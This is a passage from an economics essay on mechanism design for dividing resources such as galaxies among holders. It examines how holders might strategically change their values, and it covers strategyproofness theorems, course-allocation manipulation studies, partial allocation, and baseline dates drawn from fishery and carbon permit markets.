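The derivation for land and energy depends on a manipulator's share of the money. If all ten A-type holders in the market of 20 change their values together, they control half the money, just as A did when there were two holders. Each gains 3.8 percent, and the B-type holders lose as much as B did. A bloc with a tenth of all budgets is in the same position as one holder among ten, however many members it has.

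Each member would rather keep its own values while the others change theirs. Suppose nine of the ten spend 5/12 of their money on land, as the plan requires, while the tenth keeps its original values. The tenth also benefits from cheap energy but still buys in its preferred proportions. It ends up about 9 percent better off than if nobody had changed, compared with less than 4 percent for the members that follow the plan.

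A bloc of liars must therefore stop its members from reporting honestly. If members actually change their values, they have a reason to defect only before the change, because afterward they want the new proportions for their own sake. Agents that could verify one another's modifications and make them simultaneously would find such an agreement easier to enforce than an ordinary cartel. A bloc can also form without a formal agreement. If many holders adopt whatever values a leader recommends, the leader can move prices with their combined budgets.

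Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, formalizes this condition on shares as a theorem. The paper is about false identities, which are common in settings such as blockchain markets, where one owner can easily open many accounts. It analyzes a market-like rule that exchanges indivisible goods and slightly relaxes participants' budgets at random. This rule is strategyproof in the large if every account belongs to a different owner, but an owner with many accounts can coordinate their reports.

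Nag considers a sequence of growing markets and looks at the largest fraction of accounts that any owner controls:

- If this fraction goes to zero, no owner's gain from coordinated misreporting stays above any fixed amount.
- If it does not, and the owners concerned have some profitable way to shift demand, there are arbitrarily large markets in which an owner can still gain at least some fixed amount.

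The proof assumes that market-clearing prices are unique, that they change at most in proportion to the fraction of reports that change, and that owners' utilities vary smoothly with prices. Nag notes that the exchange rule doesn't guarantee these properties. The result therefore covers only markets that have them, and sudden price jumps could give even a small owner more power.

Nag proposes making each extra account cost more than its owner could gain from it. In an equal-budget market, a false identity would also bring an extra budget. The fixed list of holders prevents false identities, but the real holders on the list can still act together as if they were one.

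### When budgets respond to preferences

More holders help only against the price effect. If an agent's values can change its budget, a larger population may strengthen the incentive to change those values. Under Nash bargaining, an agent with square-root utility gained 22 percent by becoming linear when it faced one linear rival. Against 99 linear rivals, the same change raises its share from about 0.5 percent to 1 percent, which is a gain of 41 percent by its original values.

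A rule may also create this problem while trying to be even-handed. In *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design*, Highsmith (2026) designs a market for agencies that must give all their workers equal amounts of work. Foster care agencies in the United States often do this by assigning each new case to the next caseworker in a fixed order, regardless of the caseworkers' preferences. Under Highsmith's rule, workers report their preferences, and a computer gives them artificial money to buy chances of receiving future cases. The computer lowers the budget of any worker who would get too many cases and raises the budget of any worker who would get too few. Everyone can then expect the same number of cases, but workers who want the more expensive kinds get more artificial money.

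Imagine there are 100 workers and two equally common kinds of cases, involving infants and teenagers. The model assumes that workers want every case, but to different degrees. Highsmith shows that when there are two kinds, the rule ranks workers by how much they value one relative to the other. Here, the top half get infant cases and the bottom half get teenage ones. If it takes a ratio of 3 to reach the top half, a worker who values infant cases twice as much as teenage ones and reports this honestly gets only teenage cases. By claiming a ratio of 4, the worker instead gets the same number of infant cases, which are worth twice as much to them.

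Infant cases cost about three times as much as teenage ones in this market, so the lie roughly triples the worker's budget. With equal budgets and the same prices, the worker would have no reason to lie, because the money for one infant case would buy three teenage cases. Highsmith's rule removes this compensation by requiring equal numbers of cases. The worker then envies colleagues with infant cases and can get the same cases by reporting the same preferences. The lie still works with 100,000 workers if the cutoff is the same.

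Highsmith finds that incentives are better when the variety of tasks grows with the number of workers. If all tasks count equally toward a worker's load and tastes are varied enough, nearly everyone in a large market gets mostly their favorite tasks. As the market grows, the chance that a given worker could gain more than any fixed amount then goes to zero. In simulations where variety grew more slowly than the workforce, an upper bound on the average gain fell from about 21 percent with four workers to 5 percent with 60. These are percentages of the gap between a worker's best and worst possible balanced assignments.

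The bound also fell sharply in simulations that added only workers. This may be because random tastes tend to even out in a larger group, so about as many workers favor each kind of task as the agency needs. The example of infants and teenagers has no such balance, since many more workers may want infant cases than can have them. When some tasks counted as more work than others, the bound could exceed 50 percent and did not fall as the market grew. The bound may overstate what workers could gain, because it measures only how far they are from their ideal assignment.

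A planner dividing up space could make the same mistake by promising every holder an equal number of galaxies and assigning specific ones by preference. Holders who wanted the popular galaxies would need larger budgets, so others could gain by coming to want those galaxies too. Equal budgets avoid this because holders who accept less popular galaxies can have more of them.

### Evidence from course allocation

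Business schools provide some of the best evidence on how such markets work with real preferences. Because course seats are indivisible, there may be no prices that clear the market if students have exactly equal budgets. In 2011, the economist Eric Budish proposed giving students slightly different random budgets to break ties, and allowing a small mismatch between supply and demand. Economists call the result an approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes.

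In *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) developed a much faster way to compute these allocations and used it to test whether students could benefit from lying. In their tests, each student starts with a random budget between 1.01 and 1.03. The program raises the prices of oversubscribed courses and lowers those of undersubscribed ones. It may also adjust each student's budget by up to 0.01 to help fill every course exactly. It eliminated the mismatch between demand and seats in all the real cases the team tried.

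Because the program chooses these adjustments after looking at students' preferences, a student could affect their own budget by lying. The team therefore added a check for envy, which requires that no student prefer all or part of the schedule of someone with a lower starting budget. With this check, the rule is strategyproof in the large. But this guarantee is weak at a real school, because the theorem requires many more students than possible preferences. A preference here is a ranking of all possible schedules, and even 50 courses allow vastly more rankings than any school has students.

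The researchers instead searched for profitable lies. They treated the preferences that students had reported at three business schools (about 150, 500 and 500 students) as true. For each student, a program raised or lowered the weight on one course at a time, by factors ranging from 2 to 16,000, and kept any change that seemed to help. It estimated each lie's effect from only five trial runs, so the team retested the promising ones in up to 100 runs and then 100 more, keeping only those with statistically significant gains.

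They ran the search assuming either that a student knows everyone else's preferences but not the random budgets, or that the student knows only what kinds of preferences are typical at the school. For comparison, they tested the course draft used at Harvard Business School, which earlier research had shown to be open to manipulation.

At two of the schools, the search found at most one student who could gain under any version of the market, and never by more than 0.7 percent. It found more at the third, an Ivy League business school with about 500 students:

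| Rule | Students who could gain, knowing others' preferences | Average gain | Students who could gain, knowing only typical preferences | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market without an envy check | 21 | 13.5% | 20 | 7.4% |
| Market with the original check | 15 | 8.5% | 11 | 4.7% |
| Market with the revised check | 1 | 0.02% | 0 | – |
| Harvard draft | 107 | 23.5% | 117 | 20.7% |

Budish and colleagues illustrate the flaw in the original check with two students, Alice and Bob, who both want the last seat in a computer science course. Alice also wants to do independent research, which is free because it has unlimited places, and she values it even more than the course. If she reports this, the check doesn't count her as envying Bob when he gets the seat, because she has the research and he doesn't. The program can then lower her budget below his, even if hers started out higher.

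Suppose Alice claims to care less about research than about the course. By her reported preferences, she would then envy Bob, so whenever she has the higher starting budget, the check stops the program from giving him the seat at her expense. She still gets the research, because nobody else's demand limits it. The lie improves her chances of getting the seat without any risk, and she needs to know very little about the other students to try it. Like A with its near galaxies, she gains by understating her interest in something she can get anyway.

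The revised check closes this loophole by adding all free courses to the other student's schedule before testing for envy. Alice then counts as envying Bob if she would prefer his seat plus the free research to what she has, regardless of what she reports about the research alone. With this change, the search found only one profitable lie at the Ivy League school, worth 0.02 percent. The researchers had worked on the project for over a year without predicting the loophole, and they found it only by running the search.

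The budget adjustments behind these gains were at most about 1 percent of a student's money. They could matter so much because seats are indivisible, so a slightly higher budget can decide who gets the last one. Holders of divisible resources would usually gain much less from such an adjustment, but a unique, indivisible place would raise the same problem.

The search may understate the gains from lying because it tried only simple lies, and a determined student might find better ones. It may also overstate them because it had more information than any real student would have. Its success against the Harvard draft suggests that it can find common manipulations. Two members of the team, Budish and Abraham Othman, are founding directors of the company that sells the software. The team could not test the older version of the market, which used only random budget differences, because that program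 was too slow. They suspect that a student could sometimes manipulate it too, by listing an extra, cheap course so that its price rises and a rival can no longer afford both that course and the one the student really wants.

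## Can the price effect be removed, and at what cost?

When a market has few holders, or when only one holder wants some resource, a holder can still gain from a change of values. A planner can remove that gain only by giving up something else. *Inefficiency of strategy-proof rules for pure exchange economies* (Serizawa 2002) describes the first theorem of this kind, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972. It states that with two agents and two goods, no rule is efficient, strategyproof and individually rational. A rule is individually rational if it leaves nobody worse off than with the goods they started with. For holders who start with equal fractions of everything, this requirement is the equal-split floor.

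### Why two holders are enough

The near-and-far example, in which A's values are 3 and 1 and B's are 1 and 3, shows why. It applies to any rule that is efficient and meets the equal-split floor, whether or not the rule is a market.

Suppose A reports that a near unit is worth just over a third as much to it as a far unit. A still has a slightly stronger relative preference for near galaxies than B, so an efficient rule cannot leave A with far galaxies while B has near ones. The near galaxies make up only about a quarter of the total value A reports, so to bring A up to half, the rule must give it all of them plus about a third of the far galaxies. This bundle is worth about 3.33 by A's true values.

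A strategyproof rule must therefore give A about 3.33 when A tells the truth, and by the same argument it must give B the same. But the two holders' values can add up to at most 6, so no such rule exists.

The argument assumes that A can report a ratio very close to B's. Hurwicz's theorem likewise requires the rule to handle a wide range of preferences. According to *Strategy proofness and Pareto efficiency in quasilinear exchange economies* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2014), Serizawa extended the theorem to any number of agents and goods, for rules that must handle all homothetic preferences. A holder with homothetic preferences buys goods in the same proportions at given prices, whatever its budget.

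Narrower ranges can allow exceptions. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) mentions a strategyproof rule, dominant resource fairness, for holders that need resources in fixed proportions. The rule gives each holder the same fraction of whichever resource that holder needs most. In the earlier example of such holders, A could raise its output from 1/3 to 3/8 by changing the proportions it needed. Under dominant resource fairness, both holders still produce 1/3 if neither changes, but the same change would lower A's output to 0.3.

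### What happens without the floor

Dropping the equal-split floor doesn't help much. *Strategy-proof Allocation for Restricted Economic Domains* (Schummer 1997) proves that with two agents who have linear utilities, every efficient and strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, meaning it always gives everything to the same agent.

*On the Manipulability of Efficient Exchange Rules* (Tierney, 2016) describes a "contamination effect" that helps explain this. Suppose a strategyproof rule gives A everything for one pair of reports. By the taxation principle, the whole stock is on A's menu as long as B's report stays the same, so A gets everything whatever A reports. B therefore always gets nothing with that report, even when it is truthful. If a different report could get B anything, B would gain by misreporting, which strategyproofness rules out. So B gets nothing whatever either agent reports.

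With three agents, a rule could let C's report decide whether A or B gets everything, while C always gets nothing. This rule is efficient and strategyproof and has no dictator, but it is unfair. *Efficient Strategy-Proof Exchange and Minimum Consumption Guarantees* (Serizawa and Weymark, 2002) shows that no efficient and strategyproof rule can guarantee everyone a minimum bundle, however small. *Strategy-proofness in private good economies with linear preferences* (Cho and Thomson, 2023) shows that, for linear preferences and any number of agents, no such rule can always give agents with the same preferences bundles they value equally.

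A planner who wants a fair rule must therefore accept some inefficiency or some opportunity for manipulation.

### Trade at a rate fixed in advance

One option is to start from an equal split and allow trade only at a rate the planner chose before anyone reported their values. Each holder reports how much it wants to trade at that rate. If buyers want more of a resource than sellers offer, the sellers sell as much as they like and the planner sets the same maximum for every buyer. A holder cannot change the rate or raise its own maximum by asking for more, so it does best by reporting truthfully.

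If the exchange rate is one near unit for one far unit, A and B swap their halves and get 3 each, as in the market. If it is one near unit for four far units, both want to sell near galaxies and neither wants to buy any, so each stays at 2. A bad guess about the rate can therefore lose all the gains from trade, but never takes anyone below the equal-split floor.

Even a reasonable guess at the exchange rate can prevent trades that would benefit everyone. Suppose three holders each start with one unit of land and one of energy. Two want to spend three quarters of their money on energy, and the third wants to spend three quarters on land. At a rate of one for one, the first two each want to buy half a unit of energy, but the third offers only half a unit in total, so each buyer gets a quarter. The buyers would then trade a little more land for energy at any rate above about 0.56 units of energy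 per unit of land, and the seller would give up to 1. All three could gain by trading more at 0.75, but if the planner lowered the rate whenever energy ran short, buyers would have a reason to understate their demand.

Jackson and Barbera (1995) show in *Strategy-Proof Exchange* that strategyproof rules essentially have to work this way if they are individually rational, treat agents alike and hand out everything. The rules must also be non-bossy, meaning that no agent can change what others receive without changing its own bundle. The planner may fix several rates, and the number allowed grows in proportion to the number of agents. But Córdoba and Hammond point out that the range of possible divisions grows too, so however many agents there are, the fixed rates usually can't produce anything close to an efficient one.

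### Prices from other holders' reports

A planner could instead calculate each holder's prices from everyone else's reports. Each holder would then face options it couldn't change, but the holders' choices might not add up to the available supply. In the near-and-far example, A would face the prices at which B alone would willingly hold everything, so a far unit would cost three times as much as a near one. A could sell its half unit of far galaxies for 1.5 near units and would want two near units in total. B would want two far units, but only one unit of each kind exists.

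Córdoba and Hammond's mechanism keeps this mismatch manageable in large markets:

1. The planner sets one agent aside as the balancing agent and divides the others into two groups of about equal size.
2. The planner finds the prices that would clear the market within each group.
3. Each group trades at the prices calculated from the other group, with a small fee on trades and a small price adjustment.
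4. The balancing agent takes the other side of whatever trades don't match, or vetoes the whole arrangement, in which case everyone keeps their initial shares.

The fees protect the balancing agent. If preferences are independent random draws from the same population, the two groups will have similar but not identical prices. The total mismatch grows roughly with the square root of the number of agents. With 10,000 agents, it might be about 100 units, so a charge that leaves 0.03 units per agent would provide 300 units to cover it. In larger markets, the charge per agent can shrink toward zero and still cover the mismatch, so the outcome approaches that of an ordinary market.

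A holder can gain by lying only if the balancing agent would otherwise veto the trades and the holder can prevent the veto by asking for less. Córdoba and Hammond prove that, with n agents, the probability that any such opportunity exists is at most a constant times 1/(√n · (ln n)^1.5).

In two other versions, no agent can gain by lying. In one, the balancing agent can refuse its own trade while the others go ahead, but the amounts bought and sold may not match. In the other, it cannot refuse, so it may have to accept a loss or even deliver goods it doesn't have.

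The mechanism works less well for a holder with a unique interest. In an earlier example with 100 holders, only A had a strong interest in a certain region. The other group's reports, which set A's prices, would price that region so low that A could buy about 100 of them, although only one exists. The balancing agent would have to veto the trades, and A could gain by reporting a weaker interest. Blocs are also a problem, because a bloc's members in one group could change their values to improve the prices for its members in the other.

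*The Generalized Random Priority Mechanism with Budgets* (Hashimoto, 2013) presents a mechanism for indivisible goods that avoids both vetoes and mismatches. Agents choose in random order, at prices that don't depend on their own reports. An option is available to an agent only if enough would be left for it whatever that agent had reported. The mechanism is always feasible and strategyproof when agents know their own values, but it is close to efficient only in large markets.

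### The partial allocation mechanism

Cole and colleagues take a different approach, which also works with few holders. Their partial allocation mechanism first finds the equal-budget market outcome, then lets each holder keep only a fraction of its bundle. For holder i, this fraction is

fᵢ = (product of the others' utilities with i present) / (product of the others' utilities if i were absent).

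In the near-and-far example, B gets a value of 3 when A is present and would get 4 if A were absent, so A keeps 3/4 of the near galaxies. B likewise keeps 3/4 of the far galaxies. Each gets a value of 2.25, which is more than the 2 from an equal split but less than the 3 from an honest market.

A no longer benefits from the change of values that gave it 3.33 in the market. The market still assigns A all the near galaxies and a third of the far ones, but B now has only 2 out of a possible 4, so A keeps half of its bundle. By A's original values, that half is worth 1.5 + 0.17, or about 1.67.

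No other change helps A. Its final utility is the utility of its market bundle times the fraction it keeps, which equals the product of everyone's utilities divided by a number that A cannot affect. The equal-budget market maximizes this same product, using A's reported values in place of its true ones, so A does best if its reported values match its true ones.

Measured in logarithms, A gives up an amount equal to the total loss that its presence causes the others. Economists call such charges Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, and auctions often collect them in money. Goswami and colleagues use the same payments to explain why strategyproofness conflicts with efficiency. In their model, a rule with both properties would have to charge the payments in one of the goods, but they generally don't add up to zero, so the rule cannot hand out exactly the available amount of that good.

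### How much the holders keep

The mechanism works for any utility functions that are homogeneous of degree one. With n equal budgets, every holder keeps at least (1 − 1/n)^(n−1) of its market bundle. This is 1/2 for two holders and falls toward 1/e, about 37 percent, as n grows. The proof assumes that half of a bundle is worth half as much, so it doesn't cover values that level off. Those values allowed the largest manipulations of the equal-budget market.

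The mechanism does worst when there is a single resource that everyone wants. An equal split would be efficient, but the mechanism discards up to 63 percent of the stock. Even when tastes differ, adding holders can make the mechanism worse than an equal split. With 50 holders of each type and 50 units of each resource in the near-and-far example, each holder keeps about 37 percent of its unit, worth 1.11. No single holder could gain by changing its values in an ordinary market of that size, so the mechanism would discard most of each resource to remove an incentive that doesn't exist there.

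With two linear holders, a planner can avoid the worst results. Under partial allocation, both holders get the same fraction of what the whole stock is worth to them, here 3/4 · 3/4 = 9/16. An equal split would give each of them 1/2, so they agree on which method is better, and the planner can use that one without giving either a reason to lie. In symmetric cases like this one, partial allocation is better if each holder values its favorite resource more than about 2.4 times as much as the other. *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* (2019) describes a similar two-agent rule by Cole and colleagues, which runs partial allocation and another method and picks the result with the higher total.

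Cole and colleagues also prove that no strategyproof rule can guarantee every holder more than 3/4 of its market value with two holders, or more than about 1/2 with many. Suppose two holders, A and B, each have a favorite region that they value as much as a large common stock. If both report honestly, the market gives each its favorite and half the common stock, worth 1.5 times the favorite. If A instead claims to value every small piece equally, the market gives it its favorite and all the common stock, worth 2 times the favorite. A rule that guarantees a fraction ρ of market value could then give A as much as 2ρ for lying. To remove the incentive to lie, the rule would have to give A at least 2ρ for telling the truth, and B the same. It cannot give both more than 1.5, so ρ is at most 3/4.

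### Holders who change in pairs

Partial allocation protects only against changes by one holder at a time. If A stops caring about far galaxies, its own share stays the same, because B still loses a quarter of its potential value when A is present. But A now loses nothing when B is present, so B keeps all the far galaxies. If B also stops caring about near galaxies, each holder gets a share worth 3 by its original values, a third more than before either changed.

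Neither can improve its own share by backing out of this agreement, so neither has a reason to. A can also harm B without reducing its own share. If A comes to value near galaxies only slightly more than far ones, B's result falls from 2.25 to about 1.5, while A still gets 2.25. An agent that can commit to changing its values could use this as a threat.

### A less wasteful rule for popular resources

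Cole and colleagues propose another rule for linear holders, Strong Demand Matching. Each holder has one unit of money and receives a fraction of a single resource. The whole stock of each resource starts at a price of 1, and the planner raises the prices of resources with too many takers. The planner stops when every holder can be assigned a resource that gives it the most value for money, without the number of holders assigned to any resource exceeding its price. Each holder then spends its unit of money on its assigned resource, and anything unsold goes to waste.

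The rule is strategyproof because it finds the lowest prices at which such an assignment is possible, and no holder can lower them in a way that benefits itself. If every resource would cost at least k budgets in the equal-budget market, each holder gets at least k/(k + 1) of the value it would get in that market. Cole and colleagues have in mind cases such as Czechoslovakia's privatization in the early 1990s, when over 90 percent of eligible citizens bought vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms.

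The table compares each holder's value in the near-and-far example and in a case where two holders both value near galaxies at 3 and far ones at 1.

| Rule | One holder of each type | 50 of each type | Two holders who both prefer near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Honest equal-budget market | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Trade fixed at one for one | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Partial allocation | 2.25 | 1.11 | 1 |
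| Strong Demand Matching | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

Fixed-rate trade does so well here because one for one happens to be the right rate. A planner who can predict market prices fairly well may therefore do better with fixed-rate trade than with a rule that discards resources, such as Strong Demand Matching. Strong Demand Matching works without a forecast, but it leaves all the far galaxies unused when both holders prefer near ones.

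### Is the promise to waste resources credible?

With one holder of each type, partial allocation leaves a quarter of the galaxies unassigned. Suppose the planner later divides them equally between A and B. If both keep their original values, each gets another 0.5, for a total of 2.75. But if A comes to value near galaxies only slightly more than far ones, B keeps only about half of the far galaxies, which leaves more to divide. A ends with about 2.875 by its original values. The refund therefore restores A's incentive to change its values, because A receives half of what B loses.

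Once values are settled, however, returning the leftovers would benefit both holders and could no longer affect their choice of values. A planner who cares about the holders would want to return them, and holders who expect this would take the refund into account when choosing their values. Tierney argues similarly that agents under an inefficient rule will look for further trades afterward, and that expecting those trades may undermine the rule.

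Cole and colleagues developed their mechanism partly for shared computing, where discarding resources can mean providing worse service. Nobody can claim unused processor time later, but an unused galaxy would still be there, so the holders would have a lasting reason to reconsider the decision to leave it unused. A promise to leave a quarter of all galaxies unused forever is therefore hard to believe unless someone can enforce it against the wishes of every holder.

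The planner could give the leftovers to someone else. *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* mentions the designer, the government or the public as possible recipients. This preserves the incentives if the holders don't care what the recipient does and cannot make deals with it. But if everything within reach is being divided, there may be no suitable outsider. The recipient would also gain from larger leftovers, so it could offer A a small payment to change A's values in the way that reduces B's share. A would lose nothing by making that change.

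Strong Demand Matching wastes nothing in the near-and-far example if both holders keep their values, but it still depends on a threat of waste. If A comes to value near galaxies just over half as much as far ones, A gets all the near galaxies and B can buy only about half of the far ones. If the planner then splits the leftover far galaxies equally, A gets about 3.25 by its original values, the same as it would get by making this change in the ordinary market. Fixed-rate trade assigns every galaxy, but both holders may still gain from another trade at a different rate. The planner has to block that trade to keep the mechanism strategyproof.

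## Can fixing shares at a past date prevent strategic change?

The rules in the previous section limit the price effect by discarding resources or forbidding some trades. A planner could instead base the division on the facts as they stood at a past date, called the baseline date. Holders cannot change those facts later. How much strategic change this prevents depends on which facts the planner uses.

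| What the date freezes | What this prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The list of holders | Creating new claimants to gain extra shares | Changing values to move prices or, if the rule allows it, to get a larger share |
| The size of each share | Changing values later to get a larger budget | Changing values to move prices |
| The particular resources each holder owns | Claiming resources that belong to someone else | Changing values to make one's own property more expensive |
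| The values that the rule uses | Gaining in the division from any later change | Changing values before the date, or before trading afterward |

An equal-budget market only needs to fix its list of holders at a past date, because the number of holders determines the size of each share. Fixing who owns particular resources gives holders more power over one another, though it may look safer because it leaves the planner nothing to decide.

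### Owning goods instead of fractions

Suppose there is one unit of near galaxies and one of far galaxies, and A and B both value a bundle at the square root of the product of the two quantities. A bundle with only one kind is therefore worth nothing to either of them. On the baseline date, A owned all the near galaxies and B all the far ones. If both keep their values and trade at market prices, each spends half its income on each kind. The two kinds then have equal prices, so A and B each end up with half of everything, a bundle they value at 0.5.

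Now A becomes attached to near galaxies and wants to spend a fraction w of its income on them. Let a far unit cost 1 and a near unit cost p, so that A's income is p and B's is 1. B still spends half its income on near galaxies, so the market clears when

wp + 1/2 = p, or p = 1/[2(1 − w)].

A keeps a fraction w of the near galaxies and spends the rest of its income, (1 − w)p, on far ones. This spending always equals 1/2, so as w rises, A gives up fewer near galaxies but still receives half of the far ones. By the original values, A's result is √(w/2) and B's is √((1 − w)/2).

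When w = 0.9, one near galaxy trades for five far ones, and A gets 0.67 while B gets 0.22. As w approaches 1, A's result approaches 0.71 and B's approaches 0. Trade never leaves B worse off than keeping what it owned, but this guarantees B nothing here, because far galaxies are worth nothing to B without near ones.

If A and B had each owned half of both kinds on the baseline date, the same change would have hurt A. With w = 0.9, A must buy the extra near galaxies it wants at the higher price. It ends up with 64 percent of the near galaxies and 17 percent of the far ones, worth only 0.33 by its original values, while B's result rises to 0.55. No other change would help A, because B is sure of at least 0.5, the value of its initial shares, and no division gives A more than 0.5 without giving B less than 0.5. When tastes differ, a holder of equal fractions can still gain from the price effect,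 as in the land-and-energy example, but it cannot leave the others worse off than under an equal split.

When each holder owns particular goods, both also have an incentive to change their values in ways that leave them both worse off. If B comes to spend a fraction v of its income on its own far galaxies, A ends up with w of the near galaxies and 1 − v of the far ones, worth √(w(1 − v)) by A's original values. A gains by raising w whatever B does, and B likewise gains by raising v. By its original values, each gets 0.3 when both fractions are 0.9, but only about 0.1 when both are 0.99, because the two then trade almost nothing.

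A planner who wants to respect existing ownership can avoid this by valuing everyone's property once, at the baseline date's prices, and replacing it with a fixed budget of the same value. A and B would then have equal budgets, and A could no longer make itself richer by becoming attached to what it used to own.

### When the gain has a limit

In markets with fixed budgets and linear, Cobb–Douglas or Leontief utility, an agent can at most double its utility by misreporting its preferences. Polak shows how this limit can disappear when agents own goods. In his Cobb–Douglas example, A owns all of one good and B owns all of another. A wants to spend half its income on each good, but B spends only a tiny fraction ε of its income on A's good. If A reports honestly, it ends up with half of its own good and a fraction ε of B's, which gives it a utility of √(ε/2).

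A then claims to want only its own good. Since A won't sell any of it, the market clears only if B's good has a price of zero. B can then afford nothing, and A receives both goods, worth 1. The gain is a factor of √(2/ε), which is 10 when ε is 0.02 and grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

This depends on A receiving a good that it claims not to want at all. If A claims even a slight interest in B's good, the price of that good stays above zero and A gets the same fraction ε of it as before. A then gains only by keeping more of its own good, and the gain stays below a factor of √2, or 41 percent.

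Polak's examples for other utility functions depend on which equilibrium occurs. Suppose A and B both need two goods in equal amounts, and A owns almost all of the first and B almost all of the second. If the total supplies are equal, the market clears at any prices. A gets almost nothing if its good is nearly free, and half of everything if the prices are equal. Polak's measure compares the worst equilibrium when A is honest with the best one after A's strategic report, so the ratio is unbounded even though A reports the same preferences in both cases. He says his linear example may also be more about choosing among equilibria than about A's influence. A planner could reduce this problem by fixing in advance how the equilibrium is chosen.

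For Cobb–Douglas utility, Polak restores a limit with two assumptions:

- Every agent owns at least a little of every good.
- At least one agent wants each good, both before and after any misreport.

With two goods, the limit is then about 1.445, the same as with fixed budgets. With more goods, it is at most the number of goods. Polak gives an example with three goods in which the manipulator gains 50 percent, which is more than the fixed-budget limit allows, but he leaves the exact limit open. The assumptions don't help when agents need goods in fixed proportions, since both hold in the example above.

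These limits apply to the manipulator's gain, not the harm it does. When A became attached to its near galaxies, it gained at most 41 percent, while B could lose nearly everything. Equal fractions prevent that loss because every holder starts with some of each resource.

Polak also cites older research showing that owners can gain by withholding some of their goods from the market, or even destroying some. A holder with only artificial money has no goods to withhold.

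### A race before the date

A baseline date prevents strategic change only if agents didn't expect it. Otherwise, they make the same changes before that date. The same problem occurs in markets for fish, water and pollution rights, where governments usually base the first shares on past use, a practice called grandfathering.

*Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) models what firms do when they expect future rights to be allocated according to past use. Its examples include farmers who pump groundwater freely but expect a future market in pumping rights. Suppose, for illustration, that a farmer's profit from pumping e units is e − e²/2, which is highest at e = 1. If each unit pumped now will bring future rights worth 0.2, the farmer does best to pump 1.2 units, because the extra pumping costs 0.02 in profit but brings rights worth 0.04. If all farmers are alike and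 the total amount of rights is fixed, they all pump 20 percent more and nobody's share grows.

Costello and Grainger also simulated a hypothetical market for fishing on the high seas, using satellite data on 4,898 firms. When the firms expected to receive shares based on past catches, fish stocks fell lower than they would have with no regulation.

Regulators can try to prevent the race by basing shares on records from before they announced the market. Costello and Grainger doubt that this still works, because such markets are now so common that users of almost any unregulated resource may expect one, and the necessary records may not exist. Policymakers also don't always use earlier records. The European Union announced its carbon market in 2001 and based the permits for its 2005 opening on emissions from 2001 to 2004. Firms could therefore have earned more permits by polluting more after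 the announcement, although Costello and Grainger don't measure how many did.

*The benefits of flipping environmental market rules* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2023) describes a proposal to reverse the rule so that firms that pollute less before the market opens get more permits. Grainger explains that firms race for permits once regulators can no longer surprise them. The reversed rule uses the same anticipation to reduce pollution, which works because the regulator knows that less pollution is better. A planner who must stay neutral between value systems has no equivalent change to reward, and giving larger shares to holders with modest or widely shared values would encourage others to adopt those values.

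If everyone on a fixed list gets an equal share, agents have no reason to change their values to get a bigger one, even if they know the rule years ahead. They might still try to add people to the list. If shares instead depended on wealth at the baseline date, an agent that expected this could gain by coming to value saving over spending.

### Evidence from two clam fisheries

*A Tale of Two Clams* (Brandt 2005) compares two fisheries off the US mid-Atlantic coast that switched to tradable quotas in 1990. During the negotiations, from 1985 to 1989, people in the surf clam fishery expected quotas based on each vessel's past catch, while those in the ocean quahog fishery didn't expect quotas at all.

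A moratorium had frozen the number of licensed surf clam vessels since 1979, but owners of idle vessels sent them back to sea to build up a catch history. The median number of active vessels rose from 119 in the early 1980s to 138 during the negotiations, then fell to 56 once owners could trade the quotas separately from the vessels. Average productivity was 5.5 percent lower during the negotiations than in the early 1980s for surf clams, and about 1 percent lower for quahogs.

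The productivity figures are weak evidence on their own, because surf clam productivity had varied widely from year to year before the negotiations. The return of idle vessels is more convincing, since it fits the incentive closely and many vessels left again when the incentive disappeared. Brandt recommends choosing a cutoff date before negotiations begin and giving quotas to firms instead of vessels, so that owners don't gain by keeping extra vessels active.

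### Keeping the criteria uncertain

Nash's *Allocation and Uncertainty* (2009) describes several programs that based shares on years before the rules existed. Under one US quota program for halibut and sablefish, vessel owners and lessees qualified only if their vessels had made legal landings between 1988 and 1990, and quota size depended on landings from 1984 to 1990. The US sulfur dioxide market, which Congress authorized in 1990, based its allowances partly on how much fuel power plants had burned from 1985 to 1987. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set developed countries' targets relative to their 1990 emissions.

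Nash argues that past dates lose their effect once people learn to expect them, so regulators must keep varying the criteria. One program might count the three years just before it began, while another counts a five-year period that ended three years earlier. Even then, a firm that knows some of the next ten years will count can protect itself by fishing hard in all ten.

Uncertainty about the date may do even less to deter agents from changing their values. A fishing firm must pay for the extra effort every year, but an agent that changes its values once may keep the new ones without further effort. The change is a disadvantage only if the agent's successor acts differently in the meantime. An agent loses little by waiting if it comes to prefer far galaxies to near ones centuries before anyone can reach either.

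Nash also warns of a race to influence the criteria. If a planner picks the date after the parties know their histories, each party will lobby for the date that suits it best. Costello and Grainger cite a study of British carbon permits, where firms could appeal their allocations. On average, firms with financial ties to members of the House of Commons increased their shares.

### Keeping to the date

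Fishery regulators on the US Pacific coast announce "control dates". Activity after a control date may not count toward a future permit or quota, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Summary of Control Dates for Limiting Entry in Pacific Council Managed Fisheries* (2024). The official notice often appears months after the date itself. For a drift-net swordfish fishery, the Council chose June 23, 2014, and the notice came out on October 28. Anyone who first learned of the plan from the notice could no longer benefit by fishing more, although people who followed the Council's meetings could have reacted sooner.

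Some control dates also discourage owners from changing their legal identity. In 2000, the Council proposed that only individuals should own certain sablefish permits, up to three each, but exempted anyone who already owned permits on November 1. This put owners on notice that forming companies or buying extra permits before the rules took effect would not exempt them from the new limits.

A control date doesn't bind the Council, which may later choose another date or none, so a firm may gamble by ignoring it. Suppose that doing so makes the firm 20 percent better off if the Council abandons the date and 5 percent worse off if the Council keeps it. On average, the firm gains whenever the chance of abandonment is above one in five.

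*Pacific Dawn v. Pritzker* (Ikuta, 2016), a US appeals court decision, concerns a control date that regulators kept. They announced a date of November 2003 for a new quota program covering Pacific whiting, but didn't issue the final rules until 2010. By then, a fishing company and a fish processor had greatly increased their activity. Both companies sued because the quotas counted activity only through 2003 for fishing companies and 2004 for processors.

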